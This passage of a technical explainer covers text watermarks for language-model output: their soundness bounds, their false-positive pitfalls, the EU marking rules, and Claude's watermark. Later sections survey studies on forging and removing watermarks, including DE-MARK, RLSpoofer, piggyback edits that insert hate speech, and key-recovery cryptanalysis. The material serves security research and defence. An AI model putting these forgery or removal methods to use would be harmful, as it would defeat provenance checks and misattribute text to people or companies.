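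*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) avoids this trade-off with a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the decoding key. For every response, the software generates a new codeword and uses its bits to steer the model's choice of output bits. If the model gives the next output bit a 0.3 probability of being 1, for example, a code bit of 1 raises this probability to 0.6 and a code bit of 0 lowers it to zero. The code bits look like fair coin flips, so the average probability is still 0.3. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the output bit equals the code bit.

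The secret key consists of r parity checks and a random shift. Each check is a random set of t of a codeword's n positions, and the shift is a string z of n random bits. To make a codeword, the software picks a random string from a set whose strings all have an even number of ones at each check's positions. It then flips a small share of the bits at random, and finally flips every bit where z has a one.

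The detector removes the shift from a text and counts how many of the r checks fail. A check fails if it contains an odd number of ones. The detector flags the text if fewer than (1/2 − r^(-1/4)) · r checks fail. With r = 1,000, the threshold is about 322 failures.

The shift is essential for soundness. Without it, a text consisting only of zeros would pass every check under every key. With it, any fixed text becomes a uniformly random string once the detector removes z. If the checks are linearly independent, so that none is a sum of others, each fails with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. (Random checks are almost always independent when r is at most 0.99n, and the operator can test this and redraw them if necessary.) The number of failures therefore behaves like the number of heads in r fair coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, it falls short of r/2 by r · r^(-1/4) or more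 with probability at most

exp(−2r · (r^(-1/4))²) = exp(−2√r).

For r = 1,000 checks, the bound is about 3 × 10^-28, or 91 bits of security. About 2,000 checks would give 128 bits. If the detector tried 10,000 possible starting points for the codeword, the bound for 1,000 checks would rise to at most 3 × 10^-24.

Each check must cover only a few positions for the watermark to survive editing. If 10% of a codeword's bits have changed, a check on three positions still holds with probability (1 + 0.8³)/2, or about 76%. On average, 244 of 1,000 checks fail, few enough for the detector to flag the text. With ten positions per check, about 446 fail, which is too many. But sparse checks are easier for outsiders to find by brute force, so t, the number of positions per check, can't be too small.

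### What the hardness assumption protects

The bound of exp(−2√r) gives statistical soundness and doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. It holds even for text written by someone with unlimited computing power who knows nothing about the key.

Christ and Gunn need an assumption only for undetectability, and it concerns a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Someone picks a secret string of bits and publishes many random subsets of its positions. For each subset, they say whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones in those positions, but a fixed share of these answers are wrong. The problem is to tell the answers from random bits. Without the errors, ordinary linear algebra would recover the secret, but with them no fast method is known. One version of the code assumes that LPN is hard even for attackers who can take around 2^√n steps. Another makes a weaker assumption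 about LPN but also assumes that nobody can efficiently find sparse parity checks hidden in a random-looking code.

The soundness of a proof of inference such as NanoZK depends on hardness assumptions, so a provider could prove false claims if discrete logarithms became easy to compute. If LPN became easy to solve, outsiders might be able to recognise watermarked text, and the company would lose its guarantee that the watermark doesn't affect quality. The detector's false-positive rate for unrelated text would stay the same, although an outsider who found the key could write text to trigger the detector.

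An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the assumption about hidden checks in the first version of Christ and Gunn's paper was false for the parameters they had chosen. Christ and Gunn changed the parameters to restore the argument for undetectability. The argument for soundness was unaffected because it did not depend on the assumption.

### Why low entropy limits detection

A model that must recite the alphabet has only one correct answer, so it can't embed a watermark without making a mistake. Entropy measures how much choice the model has. A response that the model would give with probability 1/1,024, or 2^-10, has ten bits of empirical entropy.

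In the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, a bit with entropy h has an average watermarked score of 1 + h · ln 2. The smaller h is, the more text the detector needs to distinguish this average from 1. The following table shows the text length at which the false-positive bound for one candidate opening falls to 5 × 10^-17 when the threshold is the average watermarked score.

| Entropy per binary choice | Average watermarked score | Binary choices needed | Total entropy |
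|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.69 | 230 | 230 bits |
| 0.1 bits | 1.07 | 16,000 | 1,600 bits |
| 0.01 bits | 1.007 | 1.6 million | 16,000 bits |

When entropy falls by a factor of ten, the required length grows about a hundredfold. At these lengths the detector would recognise only about half of watermarked texts, so reliable detection needs longer texts. Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove completeness for responses with at least about 5.8λ√L bits of entropy.

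Ordinary writing has little entropy, about one bit per word according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025). If each token has one bit of entropy and takes 17 binary choices, the average is about 0.06 bits per choice, and the detector needs about 46,000 choices, or 2,700 tokens, to reach the same bound.

The definition of completeness uses the entropy of the particular response because a model's average entropy can be high even when most of its responses can't be watermarked. Suppose a model stops immediately 99% of the time and otherwise writes 100,000 random bits. Its average entropy is over 1,000 bits, but a sound and undetectable scheme can watermark only about 1% of its responses, because the empty response must remain common and the detector must not flag it.

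A better detector can't remove the limit entirely. If a scheme watermarks responses with only ten bits of entropy, someone can send the same prompt many thousands of times and notice that the frequencies of particular responses have changed. More generally, Christ, Gunn and Zamir show that if a scheme watermarks responses with t bits of entropy, outsiders can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t.

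Low entropy also limits how much editing a watermark can survive. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) considers a model that writes a sequence of words, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. An editor who changes at most half of the words in a response can turn it into any of at least half of all possible sequences. A detector that still detected the watermark after every such edit would have to flag at least half of all sequences, so its false-positive rate on random sequences would be at least 1/2.

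### Codes for edited and predictable text

Christ and Gunn's code can handle random deletions, but only if the text has few repeated words. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025) gives a code that tolerates an editor who chooses which words to insert, delete or replace, up to a constant fraction of the text. Each symbol in this code represents a position in an underlying binary codeword. A deletion therefore removes some information without shifting the positions that later symbols refer to. However, the vocabulary and the entropy needed per token must grow with the security parameter.

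Christ, Golowich and colleagues achieve resistance to edits with a binary code. They start from Reed–Solomon codewords, which are lists of a low-degree polynomial's values. They secretly shuffle the positions, relabel the possible values at each position, and add random errors. Their new hardness assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, is that the results look random. They derive it from an older conjecture about "permuted puzzles" and show that omitting any one of the three scrambling steps makes the general conjecture false. The watermark survives edits to a small constant fraction of the text, even if the editor knows the key. In their theorem, that fraction shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides it by about 128.

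Mazor and colleagues use a secret hash function to assign 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary, which avoids splitting tokens into bits. The model draws two candidates for each next token. If their hash values differ, the software outputs the one that matches the current code bit. Otherwise it picks one at random. Because the code bit looks random, this doesn't noticeably change the distribution of text.

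For a token with at least one bit of entropy, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and different candidates have different hash values half the time. The software can therefore choose the right bit in at least 1/4 of cases. In the rest, the output matches by chance half the time, so the overall match rate is at least 5/8. This rate is enough for a watermark that survives random replacement of nearly half the tokens, as long as a constant fraction of tokens in a long enough passage have one bit of entropy.

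| Scheme | Changes it can survive | Entropy it needs | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Edits that leave a long enough passage intact | About λ√L bits in total | One-way functions exist |
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions; random deletions if the text is varied | A constant amount per binary choice | LPN is hard for very powerful attackers, or LPN and finding hidden checks are both hard |
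| Golowich and Moitra | A constant fraction of chosen edits | An amount per token that grows with the security parameter | A special kind of pseudorandom function exists |
| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | A small constant fraction of chosen edits | A constant amount per binary choice | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Mazor and colleagues | Random substitutions of nearly half the tokens | One bit in a constant fraction of tokens | LPN is hard for very powerful attackers |

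A watermark that needs little entropy per token may still need a long text. Suppose Mazor and colleagues' method embeds exactly 5/8 of the code bits correctly, with independent errors. A parity check on three positions then holds with probability (1 + (1/4)³)/2, or about 50.8%, compared with 50% for unrelated text. To distinguish watermarked from unrelated text with a false-positive rate of 3 × 10^-28, a detector of Christ and Gunn's type would need at least 500,000 independent checks. There can't be more independent checks than positions, so the codeword would also have to be at least 500,000 tokens long.

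## Why might innocent text be flagged more often than the bound says?

The bounds in the previous section apply to a single test of a single text that is independent of the key. Some also assume that token scores are independent of each other. Ordinary use can violate all of these conditions without any attacker, and operators have reasons to choose thresholds for which the bound is weak.

### Repeated phrases

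Aaronson's scheme and the green-list scheme compute the keyed numbers for each token from the key and the h tokens before it. When a sequence of h + 1 tokens repeats, its last token gets the same score each time. The p-value calculation treats these scores as independent, although they all come from one random draw.

Suppose the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and depends on the previous two tokens (h = 2). A 256-token page contains a long run of blank lines, in which a newline token follows two other newlines 100 times. For a quarter of all keys, a newline after two newlines is green, so all 100 are green. About 39 of the other 156 tokens are green by chance, which brings the total to about 139. If the tokens were independent, a count that high would have a probability of about 10^-23, but about one key in four produces it.

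*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reports a real example, in which the green-list detector gave a p-value of 10^-21 to a Wikipedia article about a genus of insects. The article ends in a long run of newlines. It turned up in a false-positive test of 100,000 Wikipedia passages in several languages, each 256 tokens long and tested with ten keys, which gave a million results for each scheme and value of h. Earlier studies had checked only about 500 unwatermarked texts, far too few to observe an error rate of one in 100,000.

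The detectors flagged far more innocent passages than the theory predicted. They used a z-test, which assumes that the total score follows a bell curve, a poor approximation for short or repetitive texts. Increasing h, the number of preceding tokens used to score each token, brought the results closer to the theory. But reliable p-values would require h to be well above 8, and changing one word would then spoil the scores of many tokens after it.

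Fernandez and colleagues first replaced the bell curve with the exact distribution of the score, which is binomial for a count of green tokens and gamma for Aaronson's sum of exponentials. This reduced false positives but still left too many. They then scored each combination of a token and the h tokens before it only once per text. In the example with blank lines, this leaves 157 scored tokens, of which about 39 are green, the number expected by chance. With both corrections, the measured false-positive rates matched the theory, except for a slight excess at h = 0, where every token uses the same green list.

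In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) observed the same problem in a watermark computed from a text's bytes, which lets models with different vocabularies share it. A threshold two standard deviations above the average should flag 2.28% of unrelated texts, but when the detector counted repeats, it flagged 5.1% of human-written Chinese texts and 4.0% of German ones. Wang and Li also prove that dropping the repeats makes the remaining scores of any fixed text independent, provided the keyed function behaves like a random one.

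That theorem concerns an average over all possible keys, but an operator has only one. Common phrases occur in many documents, so a key that gives them high scores raises the false-positive rate across a whole language. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that removing repeats may not be enough to make p-values valid, because natural language favours some sequences of words over others. If the average rate is very small, the rate is still low for nearly every key. For example, if the average over all keys is 10^-12 for some fixed collection of texts, then by Markov's inequality at most one key in a thousand has a rate above 10^-9. If the average is 1%, the same argument gives no useful limit.

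Watermarks that carry a message, such as a user's number, have similar problems. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) derives a false-positive bound by assuming that the blocks of an unwatermarked text are uniformly random points, and notes that the rate on real text can be higher. *CORE-BREW* (2026) treats its bound as an idealised guide and also calibrates the detector on human text.

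Repetition does not affect the bounds proved by Christ, Gunn and Zamir or by Christ and Gunn. In Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, the keyed numbers also depend on position. Christ and Gunn's scheme uses a random shift, which makes the bound hold for any fixed text, even a page of blank lines.

### Text that depends on the key

The definition of soundness covers text "generated independently of the watermarked model", as Christ and Gunn put it. Much innocent writing no longer fits this description. Suppose a company drafts a press release in German and asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate it into English. The translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). If the company only asks Claude to correct grammar and punctuation, Claude may choose too few words for the watermark to be detectable.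 Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that communications teams could put an AI signature on press releases that people had drafted.

Flagging the translation is correct if a flag means that Claude chose many of the words. A reader who takes the flag to mean that no person wrote the release is mistaken, but a better detector would not prevent this mistake, because the watermark records only who chose the words. Anthropic uses the first meaning and says that a watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

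The formal definitions require the detector to flag some texts that are mostly human-written. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) divides a model's output into blocks, each with enough entropy to carry a watermark. In the schemes it starts from, the detector must flag any text that contains a close enough copy of a single block. It must therefore flag a 5,000-word article by a journalist who quotes one such block from a chatbot. This is a correct detection under the definition, but an editor who rejected the article as machine-written would be treating the journalist unfairly.

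Quoting a chatbot doesn't always have this effect. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, whose fixed wording leaves no room for a watermark even when a model recites it.

Neither guarantee covers people who read a lot of a model's output and pick up its phrases. Their writing depends on the key, so soundness does not apply, but it may copy too little for detection to be guaranteed. With h = 4, only copied runs of at least five tokens keep any of the original scores, so false positives of this kind are probably uncommon. However, no theorem limits how often they occur.

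### Many tests on many texts

A detector that looks for quotations has to run many tests. Suppose a 2,000-token article includes a 500-token quotation from a model that used Aaronson's scheme and always chose between two equally likely tokens. The quotation scores about 750 and the rest about 1,500. The tail bound is about 5 × 10^-7 for the whole article and 3 × 10^-21 for the quotation alone.

The quotation could begin and end anywhere, so the detector has to test every run of consecutive tokens. A text of 2,000 tokens has 2000 · 2001/2, or about two million, such runs. By the union bound, testing them all multiplies the false-positive bound by about two million, a loss of 21 bits. The 500-token quotation is still clearly detectable, with a corrected bound of 6 × 10^-15. A 150-token quotation is not, because the correction raises its bound from 7 × 10^-7 to above 1.

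An operator who skipped the correction and flagged every excerpt with a p-value below 10^-6 could get an average of two false flags per innocent article. These false flags would tend to cluster because many excerpts overlap.

The number of false flags also depends on how many documents an operator checks. For a billion human-written documents and a false-positive rate of 10^-6 per document, the expected number is 1,000. At a rate of 5 × 10^-17, the previous section's bound for a 1,000-bit text, the expected number is 5 × 10^-8, so the chance of even one false flag is at most one in 20 million. Similarity between documents doesn't change the expected number, but it can make the actual number vary widely. If the detector wrongly flags a legal notice that appears on 10,000 websites, it may flag all 10,000 pages.

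Providers may also want to trace a text to the account that generated it. The obvious method is to give each user a separate key and test every text with all of them. Fernandez and colleagues give the p-value for M keys as 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the lowest p-value for any single key. This is close to Mp when Mp is small. Cohen and colleagues cite 180 million monthly users for ChatGPT. With one key per user, the false-positive bound would weaken by about 27 bits, and a threshold of 10^-6 per key would wrongly link each unrelated text to 180 users on average. The detector would also have to run 180 million times per text.

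Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of keys so that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. In a simple version, each user gets a binary number, and the provider has two keys for each position in it, one for 0 and one for 1. For each block of a response, the software picks a position at random and watermarks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. Numbers of 28 bits are enough for 180 million users, so the detector needs 56 keys, and testing them all weakens the bound by less than six bits.

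This method requires longer text. A single block is enough to show that a text carries a watermark, but identifying the user requires at least one block for each of the 28 positions. Because the software picks positions at random, it takes about 220 blocks to cover them all with 99% probability. Longer numbers can also protect against users who combine their outputs to avoid being identified, but this requires even more text.

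A fixed limit on false positives also makes tracing harder as the number of users grows. With a limit of 10^-6 for the whole search, Fernandez and colleagues traced 69% of green-list texts, which averaged 149 tokens, to the right user among ten, but only 55% among 10,000. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that if a scheme uses the same statistic to detect a watermark and to identify the user, false detections can grow rapidly with the number of identities, especially for short texts. It proposes a separate watermark for detection.

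Even an operator with one key may need several tests if the model is unknown, because the detector must split the text into tokens the same way the model did. Wang and Li tried six tokenizers on each text without correcting for the number of tests, and the false-positive rate was close to that of six independent tests. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent texts, six independent tests would wrongly flag 5.9%. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests, which makes real watermarks harder to detect.

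### The price of a lower threshold

Short and edited texts have weaker watermarks, so an operator who wants to catch them has to lower the threshold. For example, a 200-token response under Aaronson's scheme with h = 1, in which the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, scores 300 on average, compared with 200 for unrelated text. If someone replaces 30% of the tokens at random, the average score falls to 249, because a token keeps its watermarked score only if both it and the token before it survive, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%.

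| Threshold | False-positive rate | Unedited texts detected | Edited texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 | 10^-9 | 57% | Under 1% |
| 275 | 10^-6 | 95% | 5% |
| 247 | 10^-3 | Over 99% | 56% |
| 234 | 10^-2 | Over 99% | 82% |

Lowering the threshold from 275 to 247 raises the detection rate for edited texts from 5% to 56%, but it also makes false positives a thousand times more common. Among a billion human-written texts of this length, the detector would wrongly flag a million. Even in a smaller collection, if one text in a thousand is an edited response of this kind and the rest are unrelated to the key, only about 36% of the flagged texts would carry the watermark.

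Longer texts largely avoid this trade-off. A 2,000-token response with the same share of edits has an average score of 2,490, and the tail bound for that score is about 4 × 10^-23.

Real responses usually offer less choice than this example. Fernandez and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter chatbot at a false-positive rate of 10^-5. Under Aaronson's scheme with h = 1, they detected 66% of its unedited responses, but only 20% after randomly replacing 30% of the tokens. With h = 4, the detection rate fell from 71% to 6%, because a token then keeps its score only if five tokens in a row survive, which happens 17% of the time.

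Strengthening the watermark can improve detection without lowering the threshold. Fernandez and colleagues detected 88% of unedited responses and 58% of edited ones at the same false-positive rate, using the strongest green-list setting they tried at h = 1. But these responses differed more in meaning from the model's unwatermarked answers than responses generated with a weaker setting did.

### Deployed detectors and European rules

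Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini models. It uses a key and the preceding few words to choose each word, so its detector also has to account for repeated phrases. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers the detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a positive result as "not fully conclusive", partly because people use Claude to proofread and translate their own work. Neither this page nor Anthropic's earlier explanation gives a false-positive rate.

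Public SynthID figures are also of limited use for judging text. *The SynthID watermark*, an unofficial guide, gives detection figures for images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For text, it describes the threshold as configurable, so the false-positive rate depends on the threshold the operator chooses.

Providers have introduced text watermarks partly because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their outputs in a machine-readable form and make them detectable. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July changed several of the Act's deadlines. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according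 to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to meet these requirements. The code is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, including content their own systems did not generate, but the code sets no numerical limit. They can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A provider can therefore comply by measuring its error rate, without proving a bound on it.

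The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens and allows for watermarks being less reliable in longer text than in very long text. Under the code, detection should also withstand changes such as word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation, where feasible. For a short text, these demands favour a lower detection threshold, which produces more false positives. Signatories should find the best balance, and may restrict text detectors to verified expert users because the results may be misleading.

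By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, which could increase the number of tests per text. One option is a shared access method that sends queries to the relevant detectors. If a service sent every text to twenty detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it could flag up to 2% of innocent texts. Another option is to add a publicly readable signpost to AI-generated content that shows which provider's detector to use. This avoids most of these tests.

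## Can a watermark be forged onto text the model never wrote?

Suppose someone wants a company's detector to flag an abusive pamphlet that the company's model never wrote. Soundness doesn't rule this out, because its bound covers only text chosen without knowledge of the key, and every watermarked response a forger collects reveals a little about the key.

### Unforgeability

A forger who has never seen watermarked text gains little from submitting texts to a detector that answers only yes or no. Every answer before the first yes is no, so the forger could have chosen all the texts in advance. By the union bound, the chance that the detector flags any of q submissions is at most q times its false-positive bound. With 1,000 parity checks, Christ and Gunn's detector has a bound of about 3 × 10^-28, so a forger who submits 2^40 texts succeeds with probability below 10^-15.

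This argument fails once the forger has a single watermarked response. The detector flags that response, and its results on altered versions of it depend on the key in ways the forger couldn't have predicted. The forger learns even more if the detector reports a score.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out an imbalance in the usual definitions. An attacker trying to remove a watermark may study watermarked responses and use the detector, but the definition of soundness allows an attacker neither. They define unforgeability as a separate property:

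An efficient attacker who can request watermarked responses and use the detector has only a negligible chance of producing a text that the detector flags but that is far from every response the attacker received.

"Far" is defined by a chosen measure of distance, such as the share of bits that differ. With an ordinary digital signature, any change to the text counts as a forgery, but a watermark with that rule would stop working as soon as someone corrected a typo.

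Soundness is often statistical, but unforgeability can be computational, which means there may be texts that trigger the detector despite being far from all of the model's responses, as long as nobody can feasibly find one.

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, reach a similar definition by imagining a ledger of everything the model has written. They apply a fixed rule to the ledger to determine whether a text counts as the model's, and a false positive is any text the detector flags that doesn't count under the rule. They consider ordinary soundness too narrow because few people can now avoid contact with watermarked models. Unforgeability would also protect honest writers who have picked up a model's phrases.

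### Studies of forgery

In 2023, Sadasivan and co-authors forged green-list watermarks by working out which tokens the key favoured. In 2024, Jovanović and co-authors introduced a method that compares watermarked text with ordinary text. According to *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this method doesn't require live access to the model, knowledge of the prompts or token probabilities.

More recently, Li and colleagues tested forgery on the green-list scheme against detectors set to a 1% false-positive rate. The most successful method, DE-MARK, produced texts that the detector identified as watermarked 98–100% of the time. When they also required an acceptable quality score from an automatic grader, its success rate fell to 47–64%. DE-MARK requires live queries and the model's token probabilities, which a provider can withhold.

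*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) assumed a weaker forger, with no access to the detector or the details of the watermark. The researchers trained small language models to reword ordinary texts so that the detector would flag them, and counted a success only if the meaning stayed similar. For PF, a watermark designed to leave the model's word probabilities unchanged, 100 pairs of original and watermarked texts were enough for a 62% success rate. Distillation, an older method, did far worse on the same watermark with 10,000 pairs.

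| Study | Watermark | What the forger used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Green list | Live queries and token probabilities | 98–100%, or 47–64% with acceptable quality |
| Huang and colleagues | PF | 100 pairs; about 1.5 hours on four graphics processors | 62% |
| Huang and colleagues, distillation with a 0.6-billion-parameter model | PF | 10,000 pairs | 6.5% |
| The same | Green list | 10,000 pairs | 35.8% |
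| The same | Unigram, which uses one green list throughout | 10,000 pairs | 13.8% |

None of these results contradicts a soundness bound, since every forger had seen watermarked text. Lowering the permitted false-positive rate also gives limited protection, because it mainly forces a forger with partial knowledge of the key to write more. Suppose the forger can make 60% of tokens green, when half would be green by chance. The tail bound on the p-value is about 0.02 over 200 tokens, but about 3 × 10^-18 over 2,000 tokens.

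### Attacks on the secrecy of pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn's argument for undetectability shows that outsiders need an infeasible amount of computation to detect the watermark once the code is long enough, but it gives no specific length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the first concrete estimates of the computation needed in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. They studied the public-key version of the code, in which anyone can add the watermark using a published encoding key, but only the holder of the secret parity checks is supposed to detect it. Under some settings, an outsider with only the public key could detect the watermark in about 2^22 (four million) operations.

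Checks on very few positions are a weakness because they are easy to search for, so an outsider can recover some of them from the public key. The way the software generates keys is another weakness. With three positions per check and a codeword of 2^17 bits, it chooses each of about 130,000 rows of the public key from only about 860,000 possibilities. Some rows are practically certain to be identical, and the codeword positions that correspond to them then agree more often than they would by chance. Wang and colleagues propose a slower way of generating keys that makes the chance of identical rows negligible.

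A third attack, which removes the watermark, is harder to prevent. For this attack to require 2^128 operations, the codeword would have to be longer than 2^24 bits. The longest model output that Wang and colleagues considered has 2^15 tokens. Even at a generous 32 bits per token, that is 2^20 bits, less than a sixteenth of the required length.

More positions per check would make the secret checks harder to recover. Wang and colleagues estimate that, for a codeword of 2^20 bits, recovering checks with 15 positions each would take about 2^128 operations. But with the detection threshold described earlier, such a code tolerates errors in only about 8% of its bits, and in their experiments on real text, about 20% of the bits were wrong before any editing.

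Those experiments also showed how poorly the scheme works at low entropy. Wang and colleagues ran it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 1,024-token responses. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 (higher temperatures make word choice more random), the detector couldn't find the watermark. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60% of responses, but the text often switched between languages. At 1.6 and above, the text was almost unreadable.

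Christ and Gunn's false-positive bound still holds after the results of Wang and colleagues, who did not attack soundness. The bound requires the checks to be linearly independent, and under the flawed key-generation method they always are, because every check includes one position that no other check uses. The same bound therefore applies to unrelated text even when the key is weak.

Wang and colleagues note that recovering part of the key can still help a forger, who can then test drafts without submitting them to an operator who might limit or notice the attempts. The Fiat–Shamir transform gives a cheating prover the same advantage, because it lets them retry false proofs offline. In the public-key version, a forger doesn't need to recover any checks, because anyone with the encoding key can generate watermarked text. A positive result then can't show that the text came from the company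 unless the company keeps the encoding key to itself.

### Signing text as the model writes it

Digital signatures can prevent forgery. Christ and Gunn, and separately Fairoze and co-authors, proposed having the software sign one passage and hide the signature in the next. Without the signing key, a forger can't produce a valid signature for a new passage. But an ordinary signature covers the exact text, so changing one bit of the signed passage invalidates the signature.

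Lin and colleagues solve this problem with a robust signature, which remains valid for any passage close to the signed one. They build it from a property-preserving hash, a short value that lets a verifier check whether another passage is close to the original.

1. The model writes a block of text in the normal way.
2. The software hashes the block and signs the hash with an ordinary digital signature.
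3. It hides the hash and signature in the next block, using a method that tolerates errors, such as a pseudorandom code.
4. The detector later extracts them from the second block, checks the signature, and uses the hash to check that the first block is close to the original.

To forge a watermark onto text far from anything the model wrote, a forger must either forge an ordinary signature on a hash the company never signed or reuse a signed hash. Reusing one requires finding a passage that is far from the original but that the hash test accepts as close. If forging the signature and finding such a passage are both infeasible, so is forging the watermark. This argument holds however little entropy the text has, although detection still needs plenty of entropy.

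The cost depends on who can run the detector.

| Version | Who can check | Substitutions it survives | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-key | The operator | A constant fraction of each block | Secure signatures, collision-resistant hashes, and LPN hard for very powerful attackers |
| Public-key | Anyone | A fraction that shrinks as the security parameter grows, and none in certain bits at the start of each block | Secure signatures, collision-resistant hashes, and a random oracle |

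In both versions, Lin and colleagues count only substituted bits, so inserting a word can make a block look entirely different by shifting everything after it. The guarantee also leaves out the last block, because no later block carries its signature. It therefore covers only the first half of a two-block text, and nine blocks of a ten-block text.

### Public detectors and attackers who adapt

A publicly checkable watermark lets a journalist or court test a text without relying on the company's word. Fairoze and co-authors' scheme already offers this. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's watermark as surviving if a small window of the text stays unchanged. But anyone can also use the public check to test repeated edits of a text until the watermark disappears.

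One compromise is to give different people different detection keys. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) proposes keys that work only for certain kinds of text. For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for submissions in one subject and give authors no keys. A chair could still misuse the key within that subject.

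Earlier proofs for pseudorandom codes assumed that whoever introduced the errors had never seen another codeword. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) defines three stronger properties.

- **Adaptive robustness:** the code survives errors chosen by an attacker who has seen other codewords, or who has the encoding key if it is public.
- **Ideal security:** an attacker who can use both the encoder and the decoder can't tell them from an ideal system. The ideal encoder returns random strings and remembers them, and the ideal decoder accepts a string only if it is close to one of these.
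- **CCA security:** a comparable guarantee for an attacker who has the encoding key and can use the decoder.

Ideal security requires the decoder to reject any string beyond an exact distance from the original codeword. A decoder that sometimes accepts more distant strings can leak information about the key through its outputs. Alrabiah and colleagues therefore hide a random seed in each codeword. When the decoder recovers the seed, it can rebuild the original codeword and measure the distance exactly. A secret tag stops an attacker from making up their own seed and message.

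Ideal security needs only the hardness assumption behind the original code, that LPN is hard for very powerful attackers. The proof of CCA security also needs a random oracle and covers fewer errors.

For a model that writes random bits, an ideal code also gives an unforgeable watermark. Lin and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to ordinary language, because the model can't follow every code bit when its choice of words is limited. A response may therefore differ considerably from its codeword. A forged text could then be close to the codeword but far from the response, and the detector would still flag it as watermarked.

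### Surviving edits and refusing forgeries

Even a perfect code can tolerate only a limited fraction of errors. Suppose an editor replaces every bit of a codeword with a fresh coin flip. About half the bits stay the same by chance, but the result is unrelated to the key, so a sound detector must not flag it. Francati and colleagues show more generally that if each symbol has q possible values, no sound watermark can reliably survive independent changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. The limit is 1/2 for bits and 3/4 for symbols with four values.

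Accepting more false positives barely helps beyond the limit. If the detector may flag a fraction c of random strings, it still misses close to 1 − c of the altered codewords, so an operator who tolerated a 10% false-positive rate would miss about 90% of them. Francati and colleagues construct codes that work below the limit, so the limit is exact for this kind of error. They also show that a routine edit can reach the limit. Cropping and resizing an image flipped about half of the signs that carried a code-based watermark, which erased the watermark but left the picture looking intact.

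The share of changed bits that a code can tolerate is lower if the code carries a message, such as a user's number. Alrabiah and colleagues consider an attacker who has a codeword for the message 0 and another for the message 1. The two differ in about half their bits, so the attacker can build a string that differs from each in about a quarter. The decoder can't return both messages for that string, so no such code can withstand an attacker who may change a quarter of the bits.

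These limits concern removal, but a detector that tolerates edits also flags texts the model never wrote. Suppose it must recognise a 200-token response after any ten tokens have changed. With GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, it must flag more than 10^66 texts for that one response. Some of them reverse the response's advice, for example by replacing a word with "not".

Pang and co-authors demonstrated a "piggyback" attack of this kind in 2024. As *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes it, the attacker changes a few words of a watermarked text or inserts hate speech, and the watermark remains detectable. The attacker doesn't have to learn anything about the key. Lin and colleagues' definition doesn't count a text with only a few substitutions as a forgery, because it is close to something the model wrote. A smaller tolerance would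 exclude some of these texts but also make the watermark easier to remove.

Some researchers try to measure closeness by meaning instead. An and co-authors (2025) train a model to be sensitive to changes in meaning but not to harmless rewording, and *DualGuard* (2025) adds a second watermark signal intended to reveal malicious changes. These methods rely on a trained model to assess meaning, and nobody has a worst-case bound on that model's errors.

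Lin and colleagues' scheme can recover the model's original wording from an altered text. Its property-preserving hash lets the detector work out which bits of a signed block have changed, so the detector can show the model's version beside the altered one. A reader can then see, for example, that someone added the word "not", and decide whether the company behind the model is responsible for the altered text.

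## How does a negligible bound differ from a very low measured error rate?

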